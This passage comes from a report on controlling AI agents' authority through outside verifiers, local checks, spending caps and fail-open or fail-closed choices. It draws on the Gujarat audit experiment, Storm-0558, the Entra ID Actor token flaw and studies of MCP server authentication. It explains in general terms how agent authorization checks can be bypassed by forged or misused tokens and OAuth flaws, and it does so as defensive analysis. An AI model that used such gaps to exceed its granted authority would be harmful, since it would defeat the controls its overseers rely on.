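Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

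The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
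- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

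| System | Auditors' readings | Backcheck readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported compliance less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

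The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few plants with very high readings. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings, though they give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

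Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted some of the package. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new rules required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work.

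### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The researchers believe that every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest, but they caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The conflict would certainly exist if verifiers hired their own auditors, though the remedy may be harder to copy.

Auditors of verifiers have nothing as simple to check as a pollution reading. A second auditor could send the verifier test requests with known answers, such as a renewal above the company's limit or one under a revoked grant, and compare the results with the first auditor's report. These tests would expose faulty rules but would not reveal that an employee had copied the signing key a year earlier.

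Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors and an authority that can impose them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Few firms may be able to assess a verifier's cryptography, and each would need time to learn the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in cases like this. They also warn that the benefits might shrink if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

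Gujarat's regulator could also punish bad results. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once. A truthful report about a verifier will have much less effect if nobody is prepared to act on it.

### California's registry of AI auditors

In September 2026, California enacted a law on the independence of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The law would therefore cover an audit of an agent's verifier only if the audit had that purpose. The law does not itself require anyone to commission an audit. CIO Dive reports that many companies have their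 AI systems audited voluntarily.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit or audit anything they were responsible for as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

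However, the law lets clients choose and pay their auditors, and it states that reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. The auditor delivers the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. In these respects California's system resembles the old system in Gujarat, which also had safeguards. An audit firm there could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports, but false reporting was still widespread. The California agency can adopt further standards of independence, so it might be able to add something like backchecks without a new law.

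### Withdrawing trust

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority by removing it from the list of authorities their software trusts. In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would do this to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a policy that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, Google based its decision on a pattern of concerning behavior over the preceding year, and the change applied only to certificates issued after July 31, 2025.

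That cutoff date made the penalty much easier to impose. The two authorities lost future business, but websites could keep using their existing certificates, some of which were valid for more than a year, and find another authority before those certificates expired. Microsoft (2025) used the same method against Entrust, rejecting only certificates issued after April 16, 2025.

Browser makers' threat to drop a certificate authority is less credible when many people need that authority. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own online services, and Microsoft delayed blocking DigiNotar in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. By Unmitigated Risk's count in September 2025, the organization behind Let's Encrypt accounted for 46.5% of unexpired certificates. Fina RDC 2020, the Fina unit that issued the three certificates in Zhang's report, had about 200. Few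 people would notice if browser makers dropped that unit, but dropping Let's Encrypt would force a large part of the web to find new suppliers.

Law can also weaken the threat. The same blog warns that EU rules require browsers to trust certain certificates from authorities that member states have approved, even if browser makers consider those authorities unreliable. At the time, browser makers were negotiating to keep this trust separate from their ordinary lists.

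An agent's verifier could be even harder to drop, because each verdict covers a single action and customers would have no old verdicts to use while they switch verifiers. If the hosting provider stops accepting a verifier on Monday, every agent that depends on it will fail to renew that day. The provider could keep accepting verdicts for existing customers for a few months and refuse new customers, but it would then be relying on a verifier it no longer trusted.

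A dominant verifier has more business to lose, so *V* is larger, but it may also conclude that nobody can do without it. In the earlier example, if *q* falls from 50% to 1%, the expected loss falls from $500,000 to $10,000, even though the chance of detection is unchanged. Relying parties can make the threat of leaving credible again by keeping an alternative ready. Companies would register their agents' grants with a second verifier, and providers would regularly send it some of their requests to check that it works. This costs money every year, and a provider may be reluctant to pay for it while the first verifier seems reliable.

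## Keeping the final decision with the party at risk

A hosting provider that cannot easily drop its verifier can still limit its reliance on the verifier. Under the fifth approach, the provider treats the verifier's "allow" as one piece of evidence, does the checks it can do itself, and limits what any verdict can authorize.

The provider bears the loss from a false accept, so it has the strongest reason to prevent one. It also knows things the verifier may not, such as the real price of the order, how many renewals this customer usually makes in a day, and whether it could cancel the contract next week. It can act on this knowledge because an "allow" from the verifier does not oblige it to renew.

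The other approaches try to make a bad verifier less likely, outvote it, or expose it. A limit set by the provider has the same effect whether a thief stole the verifier's key, an employee took a bribe, or the software has a bug, and it applies before anyone notices the fault.

### Checks the provider does not hand over

*Agent Authenticator* adapts passkeys, the cryptographic keys that let people log in without a password, for AI agents. An ordinary passkey requires a human gesture each time, so an agent cannot use one unattended. In this design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The language model never holds a key, so deceptive text cannot make it reveal one.

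In the hosting example, the company's finance director would first sign a mandate with her passkey. The mandate would identify the agent's key, the provider, the permitted actions, the expiry date and any actions that need her fresh approval. The provider would store the mandate and the agent's public key.

When the agent asks to renew the contract, the provider sends a challenge, which is a random value for one use. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the requested action, a hash of the mandate, a counter and the provider's web address. The software that runs the agent takes that address from the live connection, so the model cannot choose it. The provider then makes these checks in order:

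| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The credential exists and is not revoked | An unknown agent, or one whose authority the company has withdrawn |
| The service name and address are the provider's own | A signature that the agent made for another site |
| The challenge is fresh and unused | A replay of an earlier request |
| The signature is valid | An altered request, or one from somebody without the agent's key |
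| The counter has increased | A second copy of the key |
| The mandate matches the one on file and has not expired | Substituted or outdated terms |
| The mandate permits the action | A genuine agent exceeding its authority |
| The key has strong enough protection | A key in ordinary software where the rules require hardware |
| Any required human approval covers this exact request | A high-risk action that no person agreed to |

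If the request passes, the provider issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key. It may delegate the policy checks, but not the cryptographic ones, to an identity provider, a service that manages accounts and logins. The paper does not say which of the nine checks belong to each group, but the most natural reading is that the identity provider could judge whether the mandate permits the action and whether the key is well enough protected, while the provider verifies the address, challenge, signatures and counter.

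This division should limit the damage if someone takes over the identity provider. The intruder could approve a $50,000 renewal that the mandate forbids, but would also have to deceive or control the agent to get its signature on the request. This is an inference from the design, since *Agent Authenticator* excludes a compromised identity provider from its threat model. The protection would disappear if the provider had obtained the agent's and the director's public keys from the identity provider, because the intruder could have substituted other keys. The intruder could also cause an outage by revoking a credential at the identity provider, which destroys the agent's keys.

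Some of the checks are weaker than they look. The counter reveals a copied key only after both copies have been used, so the thief's first request may succeed. The protection level comes from a separate verifier that appraises the hardware's attestation, and the highest level can depend on the same Intel and AMD technology that the TEE.fail attack defeated. The proposal also has only an informal security analysis, with no full implementation and no measurements.

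### Capping the loss

Suppose the provider relies on the verifier alone, and an intruder uses the verifier to approve ten unauthorized renewals an hour at $5,000 each. After 24 hours, the provider has lost

10 × $5,000 × 24 = $1,200,000.

If the provider's ordering system accepts no more than $20,000 of renewals a day, it refuses the fifth one, and the loss stops at $20,000. More generally, for *n* false accepts an hour, an amount *a* for each, a period of *t* hours up to 24, and a daily cap *C*,

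loss ≤ min(*n* × *a* × *t*, *C*).

Once the cap applies, the attacker's speed makes no difference. A thousand false verdicts an hour would cost the provider no more than ten.

The bound holds only if the provider keeps the running total itself, using its own order records and prices. If the verifier keeps the total, an intruder in the verifier's system can reset it. The total should also cover the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day. Otherwise, an attacker could spend $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after.

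A cap for each customer is not enough when one verifier serves many of them. If the provider has 60 customers, each with a daily cap of $20,000, an intruder could take $1.2 million in a day. The provider needs a second cap on the combined value of all orders that depend on the same verifier. It also needs to detect the intrusion, since losing $20,000 a day from even one customer comes to $600,000 over 30 days.

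Caps also restrict honest customers. A company that needs to renew ten servers at $4,200 each could renew only four under the $20,000 cap. An attacker could also use up the allowance to block genuine renewals. The provider could ask a person at the company to approve anything above the cap, which would allow large orders but slow them down.

Some harm can't be capped at a dollar amount because it has no price. If a false verdict lets an agent delete the company's backups, the provider can limit the damage by hiding the files immediately and waiting 30 days to erase them.

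### Stolen tokens and compromised verifiers

A verifier may give an agent one token for several requests instead of answering each separately. If the token is stolen, a short lifetime limits what the thief can do with it. At ten renewals an hour, a token that lasts 24 hours allows 240 renewals, while one that lasts ten minutes allows at most two.

Web certificates are moving in this direction. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, partly because revocation is unreliable (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). According to ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt, these certificates don't include addresses for checking revocation. A certificate whose key is stolen still expires within a week.

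Short token lifetimes don't limit the harm from a compromised verifier, because the intruder can keep issuing new tokens until providers stop accepting the verifier's signing key. Binding each token to the agent's key, as *Agent Authenticator* proposes, makes a stolen token useless by itself, but a compromised verifier could bind a new token to a key the intruder chooses. *Agent Authenticator* avoids this by having the provider issue the token after its own checks. A provider that instead accepts the verifier's tokens has to rely on its cap until it learns of the compromise.

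### Acting without a clear verdict

If the verifier does not answer on the night the contract expires, the provider must choose which error to risk. Suppose a false accept costs $4,200 and a lapsed contract costs $1,000. If 1% of the requests that arrive during an outage are unauthorized, accepting them all (failing open) costs an average of $42 per request, and rejecting them all (failing closed) costs $990. Failing open is cheaper until about 19% of the requests are unauthorized.

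This calculation has two weaknesses. It compares costs that fall on different parties, who may disagree about the right choice. And an attacker who can take the verifier offline will send fraudulent requests while it is down, so the usual rate of fraud is a poor guide to the risk during an outage.

The provider can often avoid the choice by offering a reduced service. It could extend the contract for one week at the old price, about $81. The company's website stays online, and the provider risks that amount instead of $4,200. This works for renewals but not for deleting backups, which the provider should refuse to do until it has a verdict.

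In *Agent Authenticator*, the authenticator can also ask a person to approve an action. It sends a summary of the action to the approver's phone, and her signature covers only that action. This takes longer, and she may be asleep. If she receives fifty requests during an outage, she may start approving them without reading. The design reduces this approval fatigue by asking only about actions listed in the mandate, but it would take user studies to find out whether people review the requests carefully.

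Li and Xia's four outcomes separate "uncertain" from "rejected", as does the signed receipt that Krausz (2026) proposes in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*. The proposal is an Internet-Draft by one person, not a standard. It covers factual claims that an agent relies on, such as the price of a server, rather than permissions, but the format would work for both.

A receipt records whether a claim is supported, refuted, unverifiable or unknown. It also records a confidence score between 0 and 1 and the result of any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the verifier's conclusion fail). A published rule turns these entries into "act" or "halt". The agent may act only if the claim is supported, the score reaches the threshold and the conclusion survived the testing. "Unknown" therefore always leads to a halt, as does a missing or unreadable receipt, but the reason remains in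 the record.

The relying party applies the rule itself and halts if its result differs from the receipt's. This catches a verifier that misapplies its own rule, but not one that inflates its confidence score. To detect inflated scores, Krausz recommends that relying parties sample receipts and compare them with the issuer's published tests. A reference implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, which is a good reason not to let such a receipt authorize much by itself.

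Verdicts also go stale, and the draft allows separate expiry dates for the signature, the evidence and the calibration (the tests that give the confidence score its meaning). An expired signature means "halt". If only the calibration is out of date, the relying party may still accept the receipt under its own policy. It may use out-of-date evidence to review a past action but not to justify a new one. For the hosting provider, the signature on an "allow" might be valid for a day but the revocation lookup behind it for only ten minutes. After that, the provider should ask again.

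### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

A central check can stop services that are otherwise working. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces a worldwide outage to Service Control, which helps check that each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's policies and quotas.

On May 29, Google added a quota check that could not handle missing values. Google released it one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual rollout never triggered it. Google had also not put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on gradually.

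At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields and again every time it restarted. Customers' requests failed even though most of the services behind them were working. Google (2025) listed dozens of affected products, including Gmail, Cloud Storage and its identity and access management system, but customers' servers that were already running were not affected. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* names OpenAI, Shopify and MailChimp among the outside companies affected.

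Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Some large regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google posted its first notice after about an hour because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

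Google immediately froze changes to Service Control. It promised to copy policy data around the world in stages, keep new code switched off by default and spread out restarts. It also promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that requests could continue when one check broke.

Failing open is sensible for a quota check, since the likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours. It would be dangerous for a check of who may read a company's files. Google did not specify which checks the promise covered, so a hosting provider that copied the policy would have to decide for each check whether it should fail open.

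Cloudflare had an outage on the same day and took both courses. The outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes and began with a failure at an outside cloud provider that held some of Cloudflare's data (Hartman and Desai, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, 2025). Hartman and Desai do not name the provider, but the trouble started seven minutes after Google's faulty policy change. Earlier that year, Cloudflare had chosen to depend on a single storage provider. It knew this was riskier but saw it as a temporary step (Cloudflare, *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, 2025).

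Cloudflare had designed Access, its login service for companies' applications, to fail closed, so every identity-based login failed when Access could not retrieve users' identities or the companies' policies. Logins that used service tokens, client certificates or approved network addresses still worked. In a related product, people with valid session tokens could continue until the tokens needed renewing.

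Cloudflare switched off the failing calls for Turnstile, which tells people from bots, so that visitors could get through. While the calls were off, someone could redeem a valid token more than once. Hartman and Desai do not report that anyone exploited this.

The outage also disabled an emergency override for WARP, Cloudflare's software for connecting devices, because the override needed the same storage. A provider's fallback must therefore work without the service it replaces. Withdrawing an agent's permission must also be possible without that service. Cloudflare (2025) reported that during another outage that November, changes to customers' access settings either failed or spread very slowly. A company trying to cut off its agent through such a service might have had to wait, whereas a provider with its own block list could have refused the agent's requests at once.

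### Browsers and unreachable revocation servers

For years, browsers handled a similar problem by failing open. A browser could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask a certificate authority's server whether the authority had revoked a website's certificate. If the server didn't answer, the browser normally accepted the certificate. When Google's own OCSP server went down, a post on agwa.name predicted little practical effect because nearly all clients would ignore the failure.

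Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explained this choice in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections sometimes fail at random. Hotel networks may block the revocation server until a guest logs in, although the login page needs a certificate too. If browsers refused every certificate they could not check, an attacker could take many websites offline by overloading one server. Langley had raised a similar concern on ImperialViolet (2011), imagining a large certificate authority that spent six hours rebuilding a corrupted database while much of the secure web was unavailable.

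But failing open makes the check nearly useless against the attacker it is meant to stop. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* quotes Langley's comparison of such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a revoked certificate, and can then block the revocation query too.

An agent's verifier is in a somewhat better position. Someone who steals the company's grant can send it to the provider from anywhere, but usually cannot intercept the link between the provider and the verifier. ImperialViolet makes the same exception for signed programs. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program may be unable to block the recipient's revocation checks, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder. The attacker might still overload the verifier from outside, so a provider that fails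 open should use its smallest cap during an outage, especially if requests suddenly increase.

### The cost of local checks

The main objection is that relying parties hire verifiers to avoid this work. A hosting provider with ten employees would have to store agents' keys, track counters, keep its revocation data current and fix its software whenever someone found a flaw. Local checks are often done badly, and hundreds of providers could each make their own mistakes.

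Defenders of local checks can reply that a poor one does little harm if the provider requires it in addition to the verifier's "allow". As with a panel that must agree unanimously, the extra check can then increase false rejects but not false accepts, unless its software gives an intruder a way into the provider's systems. The reply fails if the provider uses the local check as a reason to drop the verifier or choose a cheaper one.

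A spending cap is also much simpler than the cryptographic checks. The ordering system already records what each customer has bought, so even the smallest provider could add up a customer's orders from the last day and compare the total with a limit.

Cryptographic checks cost more to build, but many relying parties can share the software. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox replaced most live revocation queries with a local list. Each browser downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day, which covers every revoked certificate in the public logs. Chrome's list takes 600 kilobytes and includes about 1% of revocations. Live queries had delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds and revealed which websites people were visiting. Checking a list of revoked grants locally would similarly keep a verifier from learning about every renewal.

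Mozilla took years to achieve this efficiency. Its earlier design used too much bandwidth, and the current one depends on a new way of compressing the list. Somebody would have to do similar work for agents' grants before a small provider could benefit. Firefox updates its list only every 12 hours. On that schedule, a grant the company revoked in the morning might still pass in the afternoon, and the provider would need its cap to limit the loss until the next update.

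## Do failures come from stolen keys or from faulty checks?

A hosting provider and its verifier have limited money for security, and they may disagree about whether to spend it on protecting keys or improving checks. If attackers usually get in by stealing keys, the verifier should keep its signing key in secure hardware or split it among several operators. Neither measure stops an attacker who exploits a careless check, because that attacker can present a genuinely signed statement that the signer meant for another purpose.

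Suppose the verifier has one key for real verdicts and another for practice verdicts, which any customer can request while setting up its software. A thief who copies the first key can approve any renewal. But if the provider's software accepts both keys, an attacker can request a practice "allow" and present it as a real one without stealing either key.

Besides checking the signature, the provider's software should therefore confirm that the key is still in use, that this key may sign this kind of statement, that the statement concerns the right customer, and that the signer meant it for this provider.

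### Storm-0558

The Storm-0558 intrusion looks at first like simple key theft. In May and June 2023, this hacking group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into Microsoft-hosted mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

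When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a signed statement that the mail service accepts as proof of who the user is. Storm-0558 had a copy of a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign these tokens for consumer accounts, so it could sign its own. But businesses and governments use a separate identity system with separate keys, so a consumer key should not have opened their mail.

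Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did:

1. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems at one shared address, because customers wanted applications that could serve both kinds of account.
2. It updated its documentation to explain which keys developers should accept for which accounts.
3. It also supplied a software library that checked signatures, but did not update the library to check whether a key was the right kind for the account.
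4. In 2022, the mail systems switched to the shared address. Their developers wrongly assumed that the library did the complete check, so they did not add the missing part.

The mail service then accepted a request for government email that was signed with a consumer key. The documentation left developers to check whether the key was valid for that request, but they relied on the library to do it.

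Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked when Storm-0558 began reading mail in May 2023, 26 months later. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft's staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to this manual process. They had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

### How a customer noticed

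The State Department's security staff discovered the intrusion after noticing odd access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day, they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of which applications had opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium license, and the Cyber Safety Review Board says that few if any of the other victims had one.

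The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft first suspected stolen login details or compromised devices, and took until June 26 to recognize that someone was forging tokens. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft that it was a victim, but it could not examine the earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the license.

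The mail service could not have detected the forged tokens by checking signatures more carefully, because the signatures were valid. The State Department noticed the intrusion because the intruder used the mailboxes in an unusual way. A hosting provider could also watch for unusual activity, such as a customer that normally renews one server a month suddenly renewing thirty.

### How the key got out

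In September 2023, Microsoft offered a probable explanation for how Storm-0558 got the key. Its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the crash dump to a less protected network for debugging, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft.

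On March 12, 2024, Microsoft corrected its explanation, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure signing environment. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft realized the mistake soon after publishing the explanation and admitted it to the Board in November 2023, but corrected it publicly only after repeated questions. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and the Board concluded that the company did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

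This makes it hard to say which precaution would have protected the key. Hardware that never releases a key would have kept it out of a crash dump, but might not have stopped an insider from copying it while Microsoft was creating it, another of the 46 hypotheses.

### Which single fix would have been enough

The facts in the two accounts allow a rough comparison of the possible fixes. The entries below are inferences from those facts.

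| Fix | Mail at the 22 organizations | The 503 personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service checks which accounts a key is for | Safe | Still exposed, since the key was the right kind |
| Microsoft retires the key in 2021 and its services reject it | Safe from this key | Safe from this key |
| Hardware keeps the key from being copied | Safe, if the thief copied it after its creation | Safe, on the same condition |
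| More customers have alerts like the State Department's | Exposed for less time | Little help, as few individuals could run such alerts |

A consumer key could open government mail because the check was missing, but adding the check would not have protected the personal accounts. Only retiring the key on schedule would clearly have made it useless against any account.

Even if Microsoft had been replacing its keys every year, Storm-0558 might have stolen the replacement key. Microsoft suspects that the theft was connected to an intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021. If it was, yearly replacement would have taken the stolen key out of use well before May 2023. But no direct evidence supports that suspicion, and a more recent theft would have given the group a current key.

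Both sides of the dispute can cite this fix as support, because it works only if the key is retired and services reject it. Microsoft's reason for no longer replacing its consumer keys is somewhat understandable, since a badly handled replacement can cut off every user at once.

### A missing check with no stolen key

In July 2025, a security researcher found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organizations. *One Token to rule them all (2025)*, the researcher's report, describes how a token obtained in a test account could have given access to almost any other organization's account without any key being stolen. Microsoft later listed the flaw as CVE-2025-55241.

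Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users when they communicated with each other. Entra ID signed each token and recorded in it which customer it belonged to. The Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing accounts, accepted these tokens without properly checking that the customer in the token matched the customer whose data was requested. The researcher who found the flaw could therefore have acted as any user of another organization, including an administrator with full control.

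Several other features made the flaw more dangerous:

- Entra ID kept no log when it issued an Actor token, and the old interface kept none that a victim could use to see what someone had read. Changes usually left an entry, but it looked as though a real administrator had made them.
- The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them during that time.
- The tokens bypassed the access rules that customers set for themselves, so no customer could have blocked the attack by choosing stricter settings.

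The researcher reported the problem on July 14, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. In August, Microsoft stopped applications from requesting Actor tokens for the old interface in this way. It found no abuse in its internal records, but customers have little way to confirm this, because an intruder who only read their data would have left no trace visible to them.

Guarding or splitting Entra ID's signing key would have made no difference. The signature was genuine, and three operators who jointly held the key would have signed the same token. In the hosting example, the provider would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted one customer's valid grant as permission to renew another customer's servers.

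With both this flaw and Storm-0558's stolen key, a service accepted a genuine signature without checking what the signer was entitled to vouch for. Defenders of key protection can point out that the stolen key had hundreds of victims, while this flaw has no known victims. Microsoft missed the gap both times, even though it ran both the identity system and the service that relied on it. A hosting provider and an outside verifier may find such gaps even harder to spot, since neither can normally read the other's code.

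### Cloud accounts that trust a build system

Two incidents at one company cannot show how common faulty checks are. Researchers have looked more widely for such checks in the rules that let automated systems into cloud accounts.

Many software companies use a build system, such as GitHub Actions, to compile and release their programs. The build system needs access to the company's cloud account, and companies used to give it a long-lasting password or key. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD (2025)* describes the newer method, in which the build system issues each job a short-lived signed token that describes the job. The cloud provider checks the token against a trust rule written by the company and, if it matches, returns credentials that soon expire.

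This leaves no long-lasting key for a thief to copy, but it makes the company's security depend on the rule. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring GitHub to AWS keyless authentication flaws* describes how a rule for Amazon's cloud, AWS, should check both the token's subject, which identifies whose code the job belongs to, and its audience, which identifies the intended recipient. GitHub signs tokens for all of its users, so a rule that doesn't check the subject can let in a stranger's job.

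trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* credits Datadog with finding more than 500 such roles (sets of permissions that a job can take on) in over 275 AWS accounts. In these, the subject test was missing or contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything. The figure is secondhand and comes from code that companies had made public. It also has no total to compare it with, so it shows that the mistake happens but gives no rate.

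Some of these mistakes begin with a default setting. According to Hacking the Cloud's *Exploiting misconfigured GitLab OIDC AWS IAM roles*, the AWS console let people create a role for the build system GitLab without a subject test, even though GitLab's documentation had a safe example. AWS had already changed the console to ask for more information when people created roles for GitHub and Terraform Cloud.

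Even a careful rule can become unsafe later. *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) describes how, after a company deletes a code repository or changes its user name, someone else may be able to register the old name and obtain tokens that still match the company's rule. The signature and the subject are both correct, but the name now belongs to a different person. Skverer works for a security company that has an interest in such findings, though the problem follows from how the build systems reuse names.

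The software companies use to find overly broad rules can also be wrong. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48474 · Npm · @Hulumi/Policies* (2026) describes one such tool that could report a company's settings as compliant even though a wildcard let code from untrusted outsiders take on a role. The tool failed to recognize GitHub when the rule named it in a list. This error could leave a company more confident in its rules than if it had never used the tool.

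The harm from a false accept also depends on what the role permits. *Permissions on the Loose (2026)* examined the permissions of serverless applications, which run on a cloud company's servers only when something calls them. It found 163 applications whose rules allowed every action within a service, such as reading, changing and deleting everything in a database. The study gives this as 88.6%, which implies a total of only 184 applications. Its other figures imply a total of about 790, which would make the share closer to a fifth.

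### Servers that give agents their tools

The best measurements for AI agents concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server might let an agent search a company's customer records or edit its documents.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 working servers on the public Internet. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those the researchers examined at random were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

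Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. After the person agrees, the server sends a one-time code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for a token. The researchers tested 119 of these servers and found at least one flaw in each.

| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an unknown program register any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
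| Lets a program omit or weaken the secret that ties the code to it | 81 | 68.1% |
| Does not show the person where the code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| Fails to hold a program to its registered return address | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepts the identity of a program that never registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Accepts a code that someone has already used | 6 | 5.0% |

None of these flaws requires a stolen key. The first lets an attacker register their own return address and then trick a person into agreeing, which sends the code to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues confirmed, without taking over anyone's account, that the servers accepted the faulty requests.

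The 100% figure can't be generalized to all MCP servers, because the researchers tested only servers that let programs register automatically. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be more secure. The study's nine types of flaw also don't cover whether a server verifies that a token's issuer meant the token for that server, an important check that the MCP specification has required since June 2025.

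Two other studies give very different rates. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. The corresponding figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, because it includes servers that rely on a fixed password or key. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later. Many of them were probably short-lived experiments, which makes the 91.8% figure less alarming.

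*Same Name, Different Server (2026)* scanned 14,353 servers for token passthrough, in which a server forwards its caller's token to another service, even though the issuer may not have meant the token for that service. After correcting for false alarms, the study estimates that 0.54% of the servers, or about 78, do this. The rate is probably higher among servers that handle tokens at all.

Developers also have a reason to leave out the audience check. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers (2026)* includes a case in which a server refused to work because a token's audience did not match the expected one. Users notice a false reject like this immediately and complain. If a developer responds by removing the check, the server seems to work, and nobody notices the false accepts that result.

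These rates range from about half a percent to 100% because the studies looked for different faults in different groups of servers. The studies show that developers often leave out checks when they build tools for agents. None measured how many real transactions pass through a faulty check, which is what a hosting provider would most like to know.

### Stolen credentials that still worked

Surveys of this kind cannot settle the dispute, because researchers can test a server's checks from outside but cannot scan the Internet for copied keys. Zhou and colleagues assumed that nobody had compromised the servers, so key theft could not appear in their results.

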